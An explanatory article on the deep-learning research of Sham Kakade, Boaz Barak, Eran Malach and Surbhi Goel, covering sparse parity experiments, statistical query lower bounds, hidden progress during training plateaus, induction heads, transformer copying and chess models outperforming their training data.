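# Sham Kakade's collaboration with Boaz Barak, Eran Malach and Surbhi Goel on how neural networks learn

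## Who worked together, and what method did they share?

Sham Kakade, Boaz Barak, Eran Malach and Surbhi Goel are computer scientists who study how neural networks learn. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training it means finding weights that work. In 2022 the four wrote *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* with Benjamin Edelman and Cyril Zhang. They trained networks on a small mathematical puzzle and found that a network can make steady progress towards the solution while its error rate stays the same. The paper is central to their collaboration because it gives a fully worked example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. It also combined expertise in what computers can do in principle with expertise in what networks do in practice.

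### People and papers

The line of work began a year earlier with fewer people. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021), Edelman, Goel, Kakade and Zhang studied attention, the part of a language model that lets it draw on earlier words. Edelman was at Harvard. The other three were at Microsoft Research in New York, and Kakade also had a post at the University of Washington.

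Kakade moved to Harvard in spring 2022, according to the Kempner Institute's *Sham Kakade* page, and became a colleague of Barak. Barak had worked on cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how much computing a problem requires) before turning to machine learning. When the parity paper came out later that year, Malach was at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Goel listed affiliations with Microsoft and the University of Pennsylvania.

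After that, the co-authors kept changing, according to ML Anthology, dblp's *Eran Malach* entry and the publication list of Morwani, a Harvard doctoral student.

| Conference year | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (written 2021) | Which functions attention can represent | Edelman, Goel, Kakade, Zhang |
| 2022 | How networks learn sparse parity | Barak, Edelman, Goel, Kakade, Malach, Zhang |
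| 2023 | What width and luck contribute to learning | Edelman, Goel, Kakade, Malach, Zhang |
| 2024 | What networks learn on algebraic tasks | Morwani, Edelman, Oncescu, Zhao, Kakade |
| 2024 | Whether the randomness in training matters | Vyas, Morwani, Zhao, Kaplun, Kakade, Barak |
| 2024 | How well transformers copy text | Jelassi, Brandfonbrener, Kakade, Malach |

Kakade is in every row, but he, Barak, Malach and Goel appear together only in the parity paper. Zhang's own list of papers likewise includes Barak's name only once. They were a changing set of co-authors and never a formal unit. The Harvard Machine Learning Foundations Group page lists Barak, Edelman and several of the later co-authors, but not Goel or Malach.

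Three of those later co-authors matter most here. Depen Morwani works on optimization, the theory of how training adjusts the weights, and has Barak and Kakade as advisers, according to Morwani's homepage. Nikhil Vyas was a postdoctoral researcher with the same two professors. David Brandfonbrener earned a doctorate at New York University and then, according to Brandfonbrener's homepage, worked on language models with Kakade.

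The Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for the study of natural and artificial intelligence that Kakade co-directs, supported much of the later work. It provides salaries and computers. Malach and Brandfonbrener were in its 2023 cohort of research fellows, according to its *Alumni* page, and Morwani is one of its graduate fellows. The institute has 20 research fellows and 49 doctoral students, according to its *Annual Report* (2025). Its members used more than 3 million hours of GPU time in a year (GPUs are the chips used to train most networks), and it planned to have about 1,100 GPUs in 2026. The 2022 paper used tiny networks, so these resources don't explain it, but they matter more for the studies of language models that followed.

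Most of the co-authors have since moved on, several to AI companies. Kakade is still at Harvard. Barak has divided his time between Harvard and OpenAI since fall 2025, and taught a Harvard course on AI safety that term. Zhang is at OpenAI, and so is Vyas according to the *Sham M. Kakade Group* page, though Barak's page still lists Vyas as a postdoc. Malach is a research scientist at Apple and Brandfonbrener at Meta. Morwani's undated page lists Morwani as a fourth-year doctoral student.

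Goel has been an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania since 2023 and won a Sloan fellowship for early-career scientists in 2026 (Evans, 2026, *How UT Computer Science Shaped a Sloan Fellow*). Edelman went into government. Kakade's page lists an AI safety fellowship with TechCongress, but NIST's more recent page, *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024, updated December 2025), lists Edelman as Agent Security Lead at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The team there tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to attack, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman* profile.

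### A puzzle of known difficulty

Kakade, Barak, Malach and Goel shared a method. They chose a task whose difficulty theorists already understood, trained ordinary networks on it, and then proved why the networks succeeded or failed.

They most often chose sparse parity as the task. It can be pictured as a wall with n switches and one light bulb. Only k of the switches control the bulb, and nobody knows which. The bulb is on when an odd number of those k switches are on, and off otherwise. A learner sees many random settings of the switches, each with the state of the bulb, and has to predict whether the bulb is on for settings it has not seen. "Parity" refers to whether a number is odd or even, and "sparse" to k being much smaller than n.

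In symbols, the bulb and each switch have the value +1 when off and −1 when on. The bulb's value, y, is the product of the values of the k switches that control it. If there are 50 switches and only numbers 4, 17 and 32 control the bulb, the rule is y = x₄ · x₁₇ · x₃₂.

The puzzle is hard because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a coin toss, so a learner can't reach the answer by gradually improving its score. Suppose the correct switches are 4, 17 and 32, and a learner guesses 4, 17 and 33. The guess agrees with the bulb when the product of the guessed switches, multiplied by the product of the correct ones, is +1. Switches 4 and 17 appear in both products and cancel, since (−1)² and 1² are both 1, which leaves x₃₂ · x₃₃. Those two switches are random and independent, so their product is +1 half the time. The guess is therefore right on exactly half of all settings, the same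 as a guess with all three switches wrong.

Yet finding the hidden switches takes few observations. There are 19,600 ways to pick three switches out of 50, and each observation rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so about 15 observations leave only one or two. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. A statistical query (SQ) lower bound is a proof that any method relying on noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs at least a certain amount of computation. For sparse parity, that minimum grows like nᵏ, so with three hidden switches, doubling the total number of switches multiplies the work by about eight.

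How certain theorists are that the problem is hard depends on which methods are allowed. If every observation is correct, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook procedure for solving simultaneous equations, finds the switches quickly, but it fails when the labels contain a little noise. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that with noise every method needs time that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

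Sparse parity is useful for studying learning because researchers can compare the number of training steps a network takes with the lower bound. They can't judge efficiency this way when a network learns to recognise a cat or finish a paragraph, because nobody knows how much computation those tasks should take to learn.

### Ordinary networks, then proofs

The second step is to train standard kinds of networks in the standard way. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on a transformed version of the sum. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, while the error is the share of answers that are wrong. The loss can fall while the error stays the same, for example when the network becomes less confident in a wrong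 answer.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training method. It takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little that way:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the average loss on the batch)

Here the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues drew new random examples for every batch, so a network could gain little by memorising old ones. This also meant that longer runs used more data.

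A network's starting weights and the order of its training examples are both random. A random seed is the number that fixes both, so rerunning the program with the same seed gives the same run. Because one lucky or unlucky seed could be misleading, Barak and colleagues ran each setting 25 times. They also gave most of their networks no hint that only a few switches matter, so any preference for a sparse answer in those networks had to come from training.

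Some of the networks were transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their distinguishing feature is attention. For each position in a text, an attention head scores every position it can use, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and outputs a blend of the inputs in those proportions. In a typical language model, it can use only the current position and earlier ones. The scores depend on the inputs and on trained weights, so a head can learn to give one distant word a large share and a thousand others almost none. Sparse parity is a suitable test for transformers because it also requires finding the few inputs that matter, though the inputs are switches rather than words.

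The third step is to prove a theorem. Theorems about realistic networks usually need conditions that the experiments did not. Barak and colleagues proved that SGD learns sparse parity on ordinary two-layer networks if the batches are very large. To cover batches of any size, they had to analyse an idealised network they designed, called the disjoint-PolyNet.

The steps did not always come in this order. Edelman and colleagues first derived a bound on how many examples attention needs to learn a rule that depends on few positions, then ran experiments to check how that number grows. They separately tested whether transformers trained by gradient descent could learn sparse parity.

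### Why study a toy?

The puzzle matters because it reproduces behaviour that people had noticed in much larger systems. One example is emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as a model's size, data or training time grows. Barak and colleagues point to tasks that language models can do only above a certain size. The puzzle also reproduces grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, long after the network has fitted its training examples.

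Barak and colleagues point out that such jumps occur even when the amount of data stays the same and only the model's size or the training time increases. In grokking, the model's size stays the same too. The jumps therefore can't all be explained by bigger models representing more or by more data helping to determine the answer. Something about the search for good weights must be responsible, so it makes sense to study that search on a task where the amount of computation it needs is known.

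Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, all outside the collaboration, make the wider case for working this way in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They compare simplified settings to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to solve exactly and taught physicists what to look for in harder systems. They argue that neural networks should be well suited to this approach because researchers can record every weight and gradient at every step. The obstacle is complexity, and a small task removes most of it.

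Theorists have the most complete solutions for linearized networks, whose outputs depend linearly on their weights. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that these networks hardly learn features, meaning internal detectors for the parts of the input that matter. Tasks that force a network to learn features are harder to analyse, and Simon and colleagues think each one captures only part of what real networks do. Sparse parity is one such task. The arithmetic tasks that Morwani and co-authors studied, which Simon and colleagues cite as an example, are also of this kind.

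The two programmes also differ in their aims for theory. Simon and colleagues put accurate predictions of typical behaviour ahead of worst-case guarantees, while the parity work starts from a lower bound that no method of a given type can beat. Simon and colleagues also expect their eventual theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, which they accept in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. Sparse parity is about as small and handcrafted as a task can be. They acknowledge in a footnote that a complete theory would have to cover toy cases too. But for anyone interested in language models, the relevance of a result about sparse parity depends on the evidence that the same mechanism operates in networks trained on text.

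## What did the parity experiments show about how networks learn?

The parity experiments showed that ordinary networks can find the hidden input bits that determine the answer, and that the weights on those bits grow gradually while the error stays flat. Most of the evidence comes from Barak and colleagues. Later papers by overlapping groups improved the theory and tried some of the ideas on real data.

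### How the lower bound works

About k log n examples contain enough information to identify the hidden switches. The SQ lower bound is about how much computation it takes to extract that information from averages.

In the SQ model, a learner chooses a function of the switches and the bulb and receives that function's average over the data, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so one function can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. For all the others, the error can hide the correlation. A learner that makes T queries therefore needs T/τ² to be at least on the order of nᵏ.

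If the tolerance is 0.1, one query can check at most 100 of the 19,600 candidate sets for 3 hidden switches out of 50, so checking them all takes at least 196 queries. More precise averages would reduce that number but require more data, because an average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m. Gradient descent faces the same trade-off, since each gradient is an average over a batch. It can solve parity efficiently if the gradients are very accurate and the network is specially built, but ordinary training meets neither condition.

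### The training runs

Barak and colleagues tested 15 main network configurations. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. Each neuron took a weighted sum of its inputs and applied either the ReLU function, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, or the k-th power. Another eight configurations had a single neuron whose output zigzags or oscillates as its sum grows, which lets it represent a whole parity. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums.

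They trained each configuration on puzzles with 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which 2, 3 or 4 were hidden. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024, and they also tried three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates brought the network to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. That is a lenient standard, but with large enough batches, nearly all runs succeeded.

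Three other configurations were less reliable. Two were networks with only k neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity, and the third was a small transformer. All three needed batches of at least 16, and the transformer also needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

On a puzzle with 50 switches and 3 hidden, networks of 100 neurons found the rule even when 49% of the labels were flipped at random. This is strong evidence that they weren't carrying out Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are noisy.

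Most configurations went through a phase transition, a long stretch without visible improvement followed by a rapid fall in error. But when wide networks with k-th power neurons were trained with large batches, their error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the parity problem.

### Evidence against random search

Random guessing would also produce a long plateau followed by sudden success. Trying sets of k switches at random also takes about nᵏ guesses, so the number of steps can't show whether a network is guessing. Barak and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of what they called "stumbling in the dark."

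In a million training runs, none finished almost immediately. Some should have if training were a random search, because a random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one.

They also trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights, with different random examples each time. These runs finished at similar times, but finishing times varied much more when the starting weights changed. If training had been a random search driven by the choice of examples, runs from the same start should have varied widely too.

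The researchers also varied the network's width to test whether each neuron was searching at random, independently of the others. If so, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should finish training about a thousand times sooner. They tried widths from 1 to 3 million neurons, and beyond a certain width the training time stopped improving. Extra neurons mainly reduced the number of very slow runs.

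### The Fourier gap

The alternative explanation is that the gradient already contains a faint signal about which switches matter. One ReLU neuron with every weight set to 1 is enough to show this. Let the loss be −y times the neuron's output, where y is the bulb's value. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its sum is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the gradient for weight i, averaged over all settings of the switches, is

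gradientᵢ = −E[ y · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0) ]

Here E stands for the average, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Since y is the product of the k hidden switches, multiplying it by xᵢ cancels switch i if it is hidden, leaving a product of k − 1 switches. If switch i isn't hidden, the result is a product of k + 1 switches. Whether most switches are at +1 is more strongly correlated with the shorter product. This difference, called the Fourier gap, makes the gradients larger for the inputs that matter, which lets SGD distinguish them from the rest.

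For example, with five switches, when 1 and 2 are hidden, y = x₁ · x₂. Of the 32 possible settings, 16 have a positive sum.

- **Weight 1 (relevant).** Here y · x₁ = x₂. Among the 16 settings, x₂ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, so the average over all 32 is 6/32 = 0.1875. SGD moves against the gradient, which raises the weight by 0.1875 times the learning rate η.
- **Weight 3 (irrelevant).** Here y · x₃ = x₁ · x₂ · x₃, which is +1 in 7 of the 16 settings and −1 in 9. The average is −2/32 = −0.0625, so the weight falls by 0.0625η.

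Weight 2 changes the same way as weight 1, and weights 4 and 5 change the same way as weight 3. A single neuron of this kind can't compute the bulb's value, but its exact gradient reveals both hidden switches in one step.

For larger puzzles with an even k, the relevant gradients are (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the irrelevant ones. But both shrink as n grows, and measuring the difference reliably takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples. When k is odd, both averages are zero by symmetry, and a gap appears only if the neuron has a bias, a constant added to its sum.

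### Progress that the error does not show

Real training uses small batches, so each step is mostly noise. With one example per batch, each weight of the neuron above moves up by η, down by η, or not at all. In the first step, the useful drift of a relevant weight is 0.19η and the typical random variation is 0.68η. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so if the average gradient stayed the same, 100 steps would produce a drift of about 19η and a random variation of about 7η.

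Barak and colleagues therefore looked for a progress measure, a quantity computed from a network's internal state that improves steadily and predicts success before the error falls. They used the largest distance any weight had moved since the start of training. This distance rose during the plateau, and they could distinguish the rise from the change seen when training on pure noise. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

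They caution that some progress measures are trivial, such as the number of candidates already tried by a program working through a fixed list. A progress measure is therefore evidence against a search with no memory, but it can't establish that the Fourier gap is the cause. They also computed the gap for a single oscillating neuron and found that it tended to grow during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

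They could prove why the plateau lasts so long for the disjoint-PolyNet, their idealised network. It divides the switches into k equal groups with one hidden switch in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. They analysed it under gradient flow, a version of gradient descent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Only the k relevant weights move, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If k is 3 and every weight starts at 1, each relevant weight v follows

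dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t)

The weight v reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. The irrelevant switches in each group add noise of about the square root of the group's size, and the network does little better than chance until v is comparable to that noise. The error stays at 49% or worse for about 97% of the time before convergence with 10,000 switches per group, and for about two-thirds of it with 100. The theorem covers every k of 3 or more, and that share of the time approaches 100% as the groups grow.

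### How much the theory explains

The main theorem about ordinary two-layer networks covers much less than the experiments did. It requires an even k, starting weights of exactly +1 or −1 arranged in matching pairs, and batches on the order of nᵏ examples. With batches that large, the hidden switches stand out after a single step, and only the second layer is trained after that. The theorem therefore confirms that the gradient contains the information needed to find the switches, but not that small batches gradually accumulate it. For other common starting weights, Barak and colleagues had no proof, but they calculated the gaps numerically on 15 switches and often found them to be of similar size.

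At a constant learning rate, the favourable scaling seen on small puzzles doesn't last, and training time grows faster for larger n. The researchers hypothesize that the weights drift from their starting values before enough data has accumulated, which distorts the signal. They call the setting "heavily-idealized" and see no direct societal impact in the results.

A 2024 paper by Kou, Gu, Kakade and colleagues, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, closed part of the theoretical gap by reducing the number of examples in the guarantee from about nᵏ⁺¹ to about nᵏ⁻¹. With four hidden switches, doubling n now multiplies the required data by about 8, compared with 32 before. Each example involves about n queries per neuron, so the total number of queries grows like nᵏ, which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors.

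They used sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Their version ignores gradients below a threshold and shrinks all weights a little at each step. About half the neurons start with signs that suit the task. In these neurons, the gradient exactly offsets the shrinkage of the relevant weights, so those weights keep their size while the irrelevant ones fade. In the other neurons, all the weights fade. After a number of steps proportional to k log n, the network is close to one that computes the parity.

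This result still requires very large batches, and its neurons raise their sums to the k-th power, so the designer has to know k in advance. Kou and colleagues list the reliance on sign SGD and polynomial neurons as limitations. They say an earlier proof by Glasgow matches the bound for k = 2 using ReLU neurons and ordinary SGD. For larger k, no proof yet covers the small-batch training of ordinary ReLU networks in the 2022 experiments.

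### Does the noise in training help?

If networks found solutions by random search, the noise in SGD would help them find those solutions. Many researchers believed the noise helps for a different reason, which is that small batches give noisier gradients and small batches often lead to solutions that work better on new examples when a network goes over the same data many times.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, including Barak and Kakade, tested in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) whether this also holds when a network sees each example only once, as is common for large language models. They trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and ConvNext-T, and the language model GPT-2-small with different batch sizes. They compared the results after equal numbers of steps, so larger batches had the advantage of more data per step. One of the three tests only approximated a single pass, using ten passes over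 randomly altered images.

With repeated data, networks trained with less noise improved faster at first but often got stuck at a higher loss. With fresh data, less noise was better throughout. The only benefit of small batches was that each step took less computation.

In a second experiment, Vyas and colleagues tested whether noise sends training in a different direction or only slows it down. They trained ResNet-18 and GPT-2-small with small batches and then switched to large ones. The loss dropped sharply and from then on followed nearly the same curve as in a run that used large batches throughout, though sometimes with a delay. They call this common route the "golden path". They also found that networks trained with different amounts of noise computed similar functions, though the weights need not match. Vyas and colleagues cite a simple constructed example in which noise does help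 training escape a poor solution.

This fits the parity finding that timing depends little on which examples are drawn. But the experiments measured the overall loss and the networks' outputs, not the learning of any particular skill, so they don't show whether something like the Fourier gap operates in language models.

### Data, width, time and luck

Barak and colleagues mostly gave their networks unlimited fresh data. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, asked what happens when the data is limited. They rewrote the SQ lower bound to cover four resources at once. Leaving out logarithmic factors, SGD can succeed only if

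weights × steps × examples > ½ × success probability × number of candidate sets

Someone who accepts a lower chance of success needs less of the other resources. For 3 hidden switches out of 50, near-certain success requires the product of weights, examples and steps to be at least about 9,800. A network with 5,000 weights meets this requirement with two examples and one step, although two examples can't identify the switches. The bound is therefore far too low to predict what a small puzzle needs, but it does show how the requirement grows and that more of one resource might make up for less of another.

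Width can make up for missing data because a wider network is more likely to contain neurons that start with the right connections. Suppose each neuron starts connected to only 11 of 50 switches, chosen at random, and 4 switches are hidden. About one neuron in 700 is connected to all four. For that neuron, the other 39 switches add no noise at the start, so the number of examples needed to detect the Fourier gap is on the order of 11³, or about 1,300, instead of 50³, or 125,000. A network with several thousand neurons will almost certainly contain a few of these "lottery tickets", while a network with ten probably won't. The full guarantee for training such a network requires more data than this estimate.

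This is consistent with the 2022 finding that extra width didn't speed up training in proportion. A wide network searches many starting points in parallel, but each neuron still has to build up its signal step by step.

Edelman and colleagues tested these ideas in about 200,000 training runs. They used 50 to 300 switches with 3 or 4 hidden, 100 to 1 million examples, and 10 to 100,000 neurons, and repeated each setting 50 times. Wide networks often succeeded with far fewer than nᵏ examples, and adding neurons never noticeably reduced the success rate. Classical theory would predict the opposite, since a larger network can more easily memorise its training data. Starting each neuron with two non-zero weights helped further. More data sometimes made success less likely, and the researchers don't explain why.

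They also looked for the lottery tickets directly. After training a network of 100 neurons to find 5 hidden switches out of 50, they kept the 5 neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their original values, and trained the neurons again on their own. These neurons learned quickly, while most groups of five with new random starting weights did not.

Finally, they tried the same method on 16 real classification datasets from fields such as health care, finance and physics. These were tables of numbers, on which neural networks often do worse than random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. As in sparse parity, many columns in such tables are irrelevant, and the answer can change abruptly with the ones that matter. Wider networks almost always did better. Sparse starting weights helped on only some datasets, especially when there was little training data,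 and the best networks beat well-tuned random forests in only some cases.

Edelman and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary. The gains are consistent with lottery-ticket neurons, but nobody knows which combinations of columns determine the answers in these datasets, so width and sparse starting weights could help for other reasons.

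## What did the same method show about transformers?

Transformers are good at finding and retrieving a few relevant pieces of a long input. During training, they can also stay at a simple, mediocre solution for a long time before they reach the right one. The evidence comes mainly from small tasks that theorists can analyse, as in the parity studies. Later projects on chess and on training methods were closer to practice.

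### Picking out a few relevant inputs

In their 2021 attention paper, Edelman and colleagues studied how a transformer's data needs grow with the length of its context, the text it can draw on. They proved that for a layer with bounded weights, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the context length, even though every extra position is another place where the relevant information could be. Going from 1,000 positions to 1 million doubles the logarithm.

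The proof counts how many meaningfully different functions such a layer can compute. The fewer there are, the fewer examples it takes to rule out the wrong ones. Attention keeps the number small because its shares always add up to one. If the scores change slightly, the shares change in total by at most twice the largest change in any one score, however many positions there are.

Edelman and colleagues also showed that bounded weights are enough to represent any rule that depends on only a few positions. The attention head puts nearly all its weight on those positions, and an ordinary network then computes the rule from them. For an arbitrary rule on s yes-or-no inputs, that network may need about 2ˢ weights, so s has to be small. They call this "sparse variable creation" because the layer makes a new variable from only a few inputs.

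To check the prediction, they trained transformers on a rule that is true only when three hidden switches are all on. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than the total number of switches. In sample runs with 400 switches, a transformer overfitted on 100 examples but found the rule with 200. The guarantee assumes that the markers for each input's position are fixed. If training adjusts them too, the bound can grow in proportion to the context length.

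The theorem limits how much data a transformer needs, but gradient descent could still fail to find the right weights. This question arose when Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sparse parity with 3 hidden switches out of 10, 15 or 20. The networks went abruptly from random guessing to perfect answers. The researchers left open why training succeeded, which was the question studied in the 2022 parity experiments.

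### Learning to count pairs

In sparse parity, the rule stays the same throughout training. Language models also have to pick up patterns from the text they are given, which researchers call in-context learning. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, including Goel and Malach, designed a small task to study it.

The task uses Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. (A token is the unit a model reads, usually a word or part of a word, but here one of two or three numbers.) Each training sequence has its own random transition probabilities, so memorising old sequences doesn't help, and the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence it is reading.

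To predict what follows a 2, the best method is to count what followed the earlier 2s:

probability of a token = (count + 1) / (total + number of states)

Here the count is how often that token has followed a 2, the total is how often any token has followed a 2, and the states are the possible tokens. Adding 1 keeps a pair that hasn't appeared yet from getting a probability of zero. Suppose there are three states and the sequence so far is 2 1 2 3 2 1 1 2 1 3 2. Four of the 2s are followed by another token, so the total is 4.

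| Next token | Times it followed a 2 | Prediction from pairs | Share of all 11 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4/7 (57%) | 4/11 (36%) |
| 2 | 0 | 1/7 (14%) | 5/11 (45%) |
| 3 | 1 | 2/7 (29%) | 2/11 (18%) |

A model that only counts single tokens would pick 2 as the most likely successor, but the pair counts make it the least likely.

Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers with two attention layers and measured how close their predictions were to each strategy. At first, the transformers gave every token the same probability. They soon switched to single-token counts, and the loss then barely improved for a long time. Finally it dropped quickly again, almost to the best possible value, as the predictions came to match the pair counts. When the next token depended on the previous two, there were four stages instead of three.

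The final solution is a version of the induction head, a mechanism that other researchers had already found in language models. It needs both layers:

- In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of that token.
- In the second layer, the current token attends to every position whose stored token matches it. In the example, these are the four positions that come right after an earlier 2. Three hold a 1 and one holds a 3, so the blended output is three-quarters 1 and one-quarter 3.

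With a long context, these proportions are nearly the same as the formula's. The trained transformers' attention patterns matched this design, and a one-layer transformer never made the final drop.

The evidence suggests that single-token counting slows the transformers' learning rather than helping it. When the researchers trained transformers on chains where single-token counts carry no information, the transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

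A simplified model suggests why. It has one set of weights for how far back to look and another for which tokens to match. The first step of gradient descent moves the matching weights in the right direction, but the look-back weights mostly shift towards the current token. Looking back by one position becomes dominant only at the second step, when the matching weights are partly learned. Until then, the model roughly counts single tokens.

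This analysis also predicted that, for a while, the first layer would favour looking back by any odd number of positions, though only looking back by one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in real transformers, which is good evidence that the simple model captures part of what happens. It doesn't capture everything, since it spends little or no time on the plateau.

The explanation differs from the one for sparse parity, where a signal grows slowly during the plateau without showing in the loss, and there is no partly correct solution to settle on. A flat stretch in the loss can therefore have more than one cause.

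The transformers in this study had an unlimited supply of new chains. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) tested limited supplies of between 1 and 10,000 chains, each with 30 states. With few chains, large transformers memorised the transition probabilities and failed on new chains. Very small transformers neither memorised nor generalised. Once both the model and the number of chains were large enough, the transformers suddenly began to estimate probabilities from context, and the induction head appeared. Randomly renaming the states in every sequence produced the same result with a single chain.

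### Copying by lookup

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, including Kakade and Malach, 2024) used copying to compare transformers with models that have a fixed-size memory. Looking up one token isn't enough to copy a random string, because each letter appears many times. A transformer keeps all earlier tokens available, so each new token takes more memory and computation as the text grows. A fixed-memory model, such as Mamba, only updates a summary of constant size, so it needs less memory and computation to process long texts.

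Jelassi and colleagues proved that a small two-layer transformer can copy by lookup. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds them in the input, and outputs whatever comes next there. This can go wrong only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the input. For L random letters from an alphabet of D, the probability that a run of n letters repeats is less than

L² / Dⁿ

With 300 letters, an alphabet of 26 and five-letter lookups, the bound is 90,000 / 11,881,376, or about 0.8%. With four-letter lookups, it is about 20%. Making the string ten times as long makes the bound 100 times larger, but adding two letters to each lookup makes it 676 times smaller. A slightly larger transformer can therefore copy much longer strings.

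A fixed-memory model can't copy more than it can store. Each possible state of its memory leads to one output, so the number of strings it can copy is at most the number of states. There are 26³⁰⁰ strings of 300 letters, and to copy half of them correctly the model needs at least

300 × log₂ 26 − 1 ≈ 1,409 bits

That is only about 45 32-bit numbers, and practical models have much more memory. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 such numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So the theorem doesn't predict that real models will fail at 300 letters. Experiments are needed to show whether they learn to use their memory for copying.

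In those experiments, transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights learned to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best fixed-memory model. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters and were then tested on longer ones. The fixed-memory models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. A transformer in which some heads could attend only to the most recent tokens, as in the proof, remained almost perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters.

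The researchers also checked whether this transformer copies by lookup. They planted repeated runs of letters in the strings, which should confuse a lookup if the runs are long enough. Accuracy held up for repeats of up to four letters and dropped for repeats of five or more, as it would for a program that looks up five letters at a time.

A further test showed that the other models were limited by memory. They did poorly when they read a string before learning which part to retrieve. When they learned this first, they could ignore the rest of the string, and they handled longer strings perfectly.

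Jelassi and colleagues then compared existing language models, the Pythia transformers and Mamba, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Both families had trained on the same text, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting it. Yet the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries, and did far better at copying ordinary text. On questions about a paragraph, the two 2.8-billion-weight models were about equal for short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. Models with similar average prediction loss can therefore differ greatly in a particular ability.

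These results are from 2024 and concern models without attention. Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids that add an attention-like mechanism to a fixed-memory model, and developers now train such hybrids at scale. Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained one with 72 billion weights at the chipmaker Nvidia (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). The theoretical memory limit doesn't apply to a hybrid whose attention layers can access the whole input, but that doesn't settle how well hybrids learn to copy. The Nvidia study is about training methods.

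### Playing better than the training data

*Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang, Zhu and colleagues including Kakade, Malach and Benjamin Edelman, tested whether a transformer that learns by imitation can do better than the people it imitates. (Edwin Zhang is not the Cyril Zhang of the parity paper.) The researchers trained transformers to predict the next move in online chess games, using only the text of the games, without a board or the rules.

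One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, another from players up to 1,300, and a third from players up to 1,500. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500, but only when temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its options, was low. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts a player would, while near zero it almost always picks the most likely move.

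Low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the best move, because that is the players' most common choice. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting an imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best player it learned from, since it only reproduces the average of all the players.

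The vote helps only when players make different mistakes. The third model did not surpass the 1,500-rated players, and the researchers suspect that those players' moves were too similar. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1,500 did vary less than those of the weaker groups. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the comparison leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

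A follow-up, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways to outperform the sources. It replaced the players with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places:

- **Independent mistakes.** With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.
- **Different specialities.** Even when experts shared the same misconceptions, the model could become almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough experts and they wrote more often about what they knew.
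- **Combining knowledge.** Some questions required two facts that no single expert knew. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

The last result goes beyond a majority vote but is also the weakest. Writing out the intermediate step splits the problem into two questions that some expert could answer.

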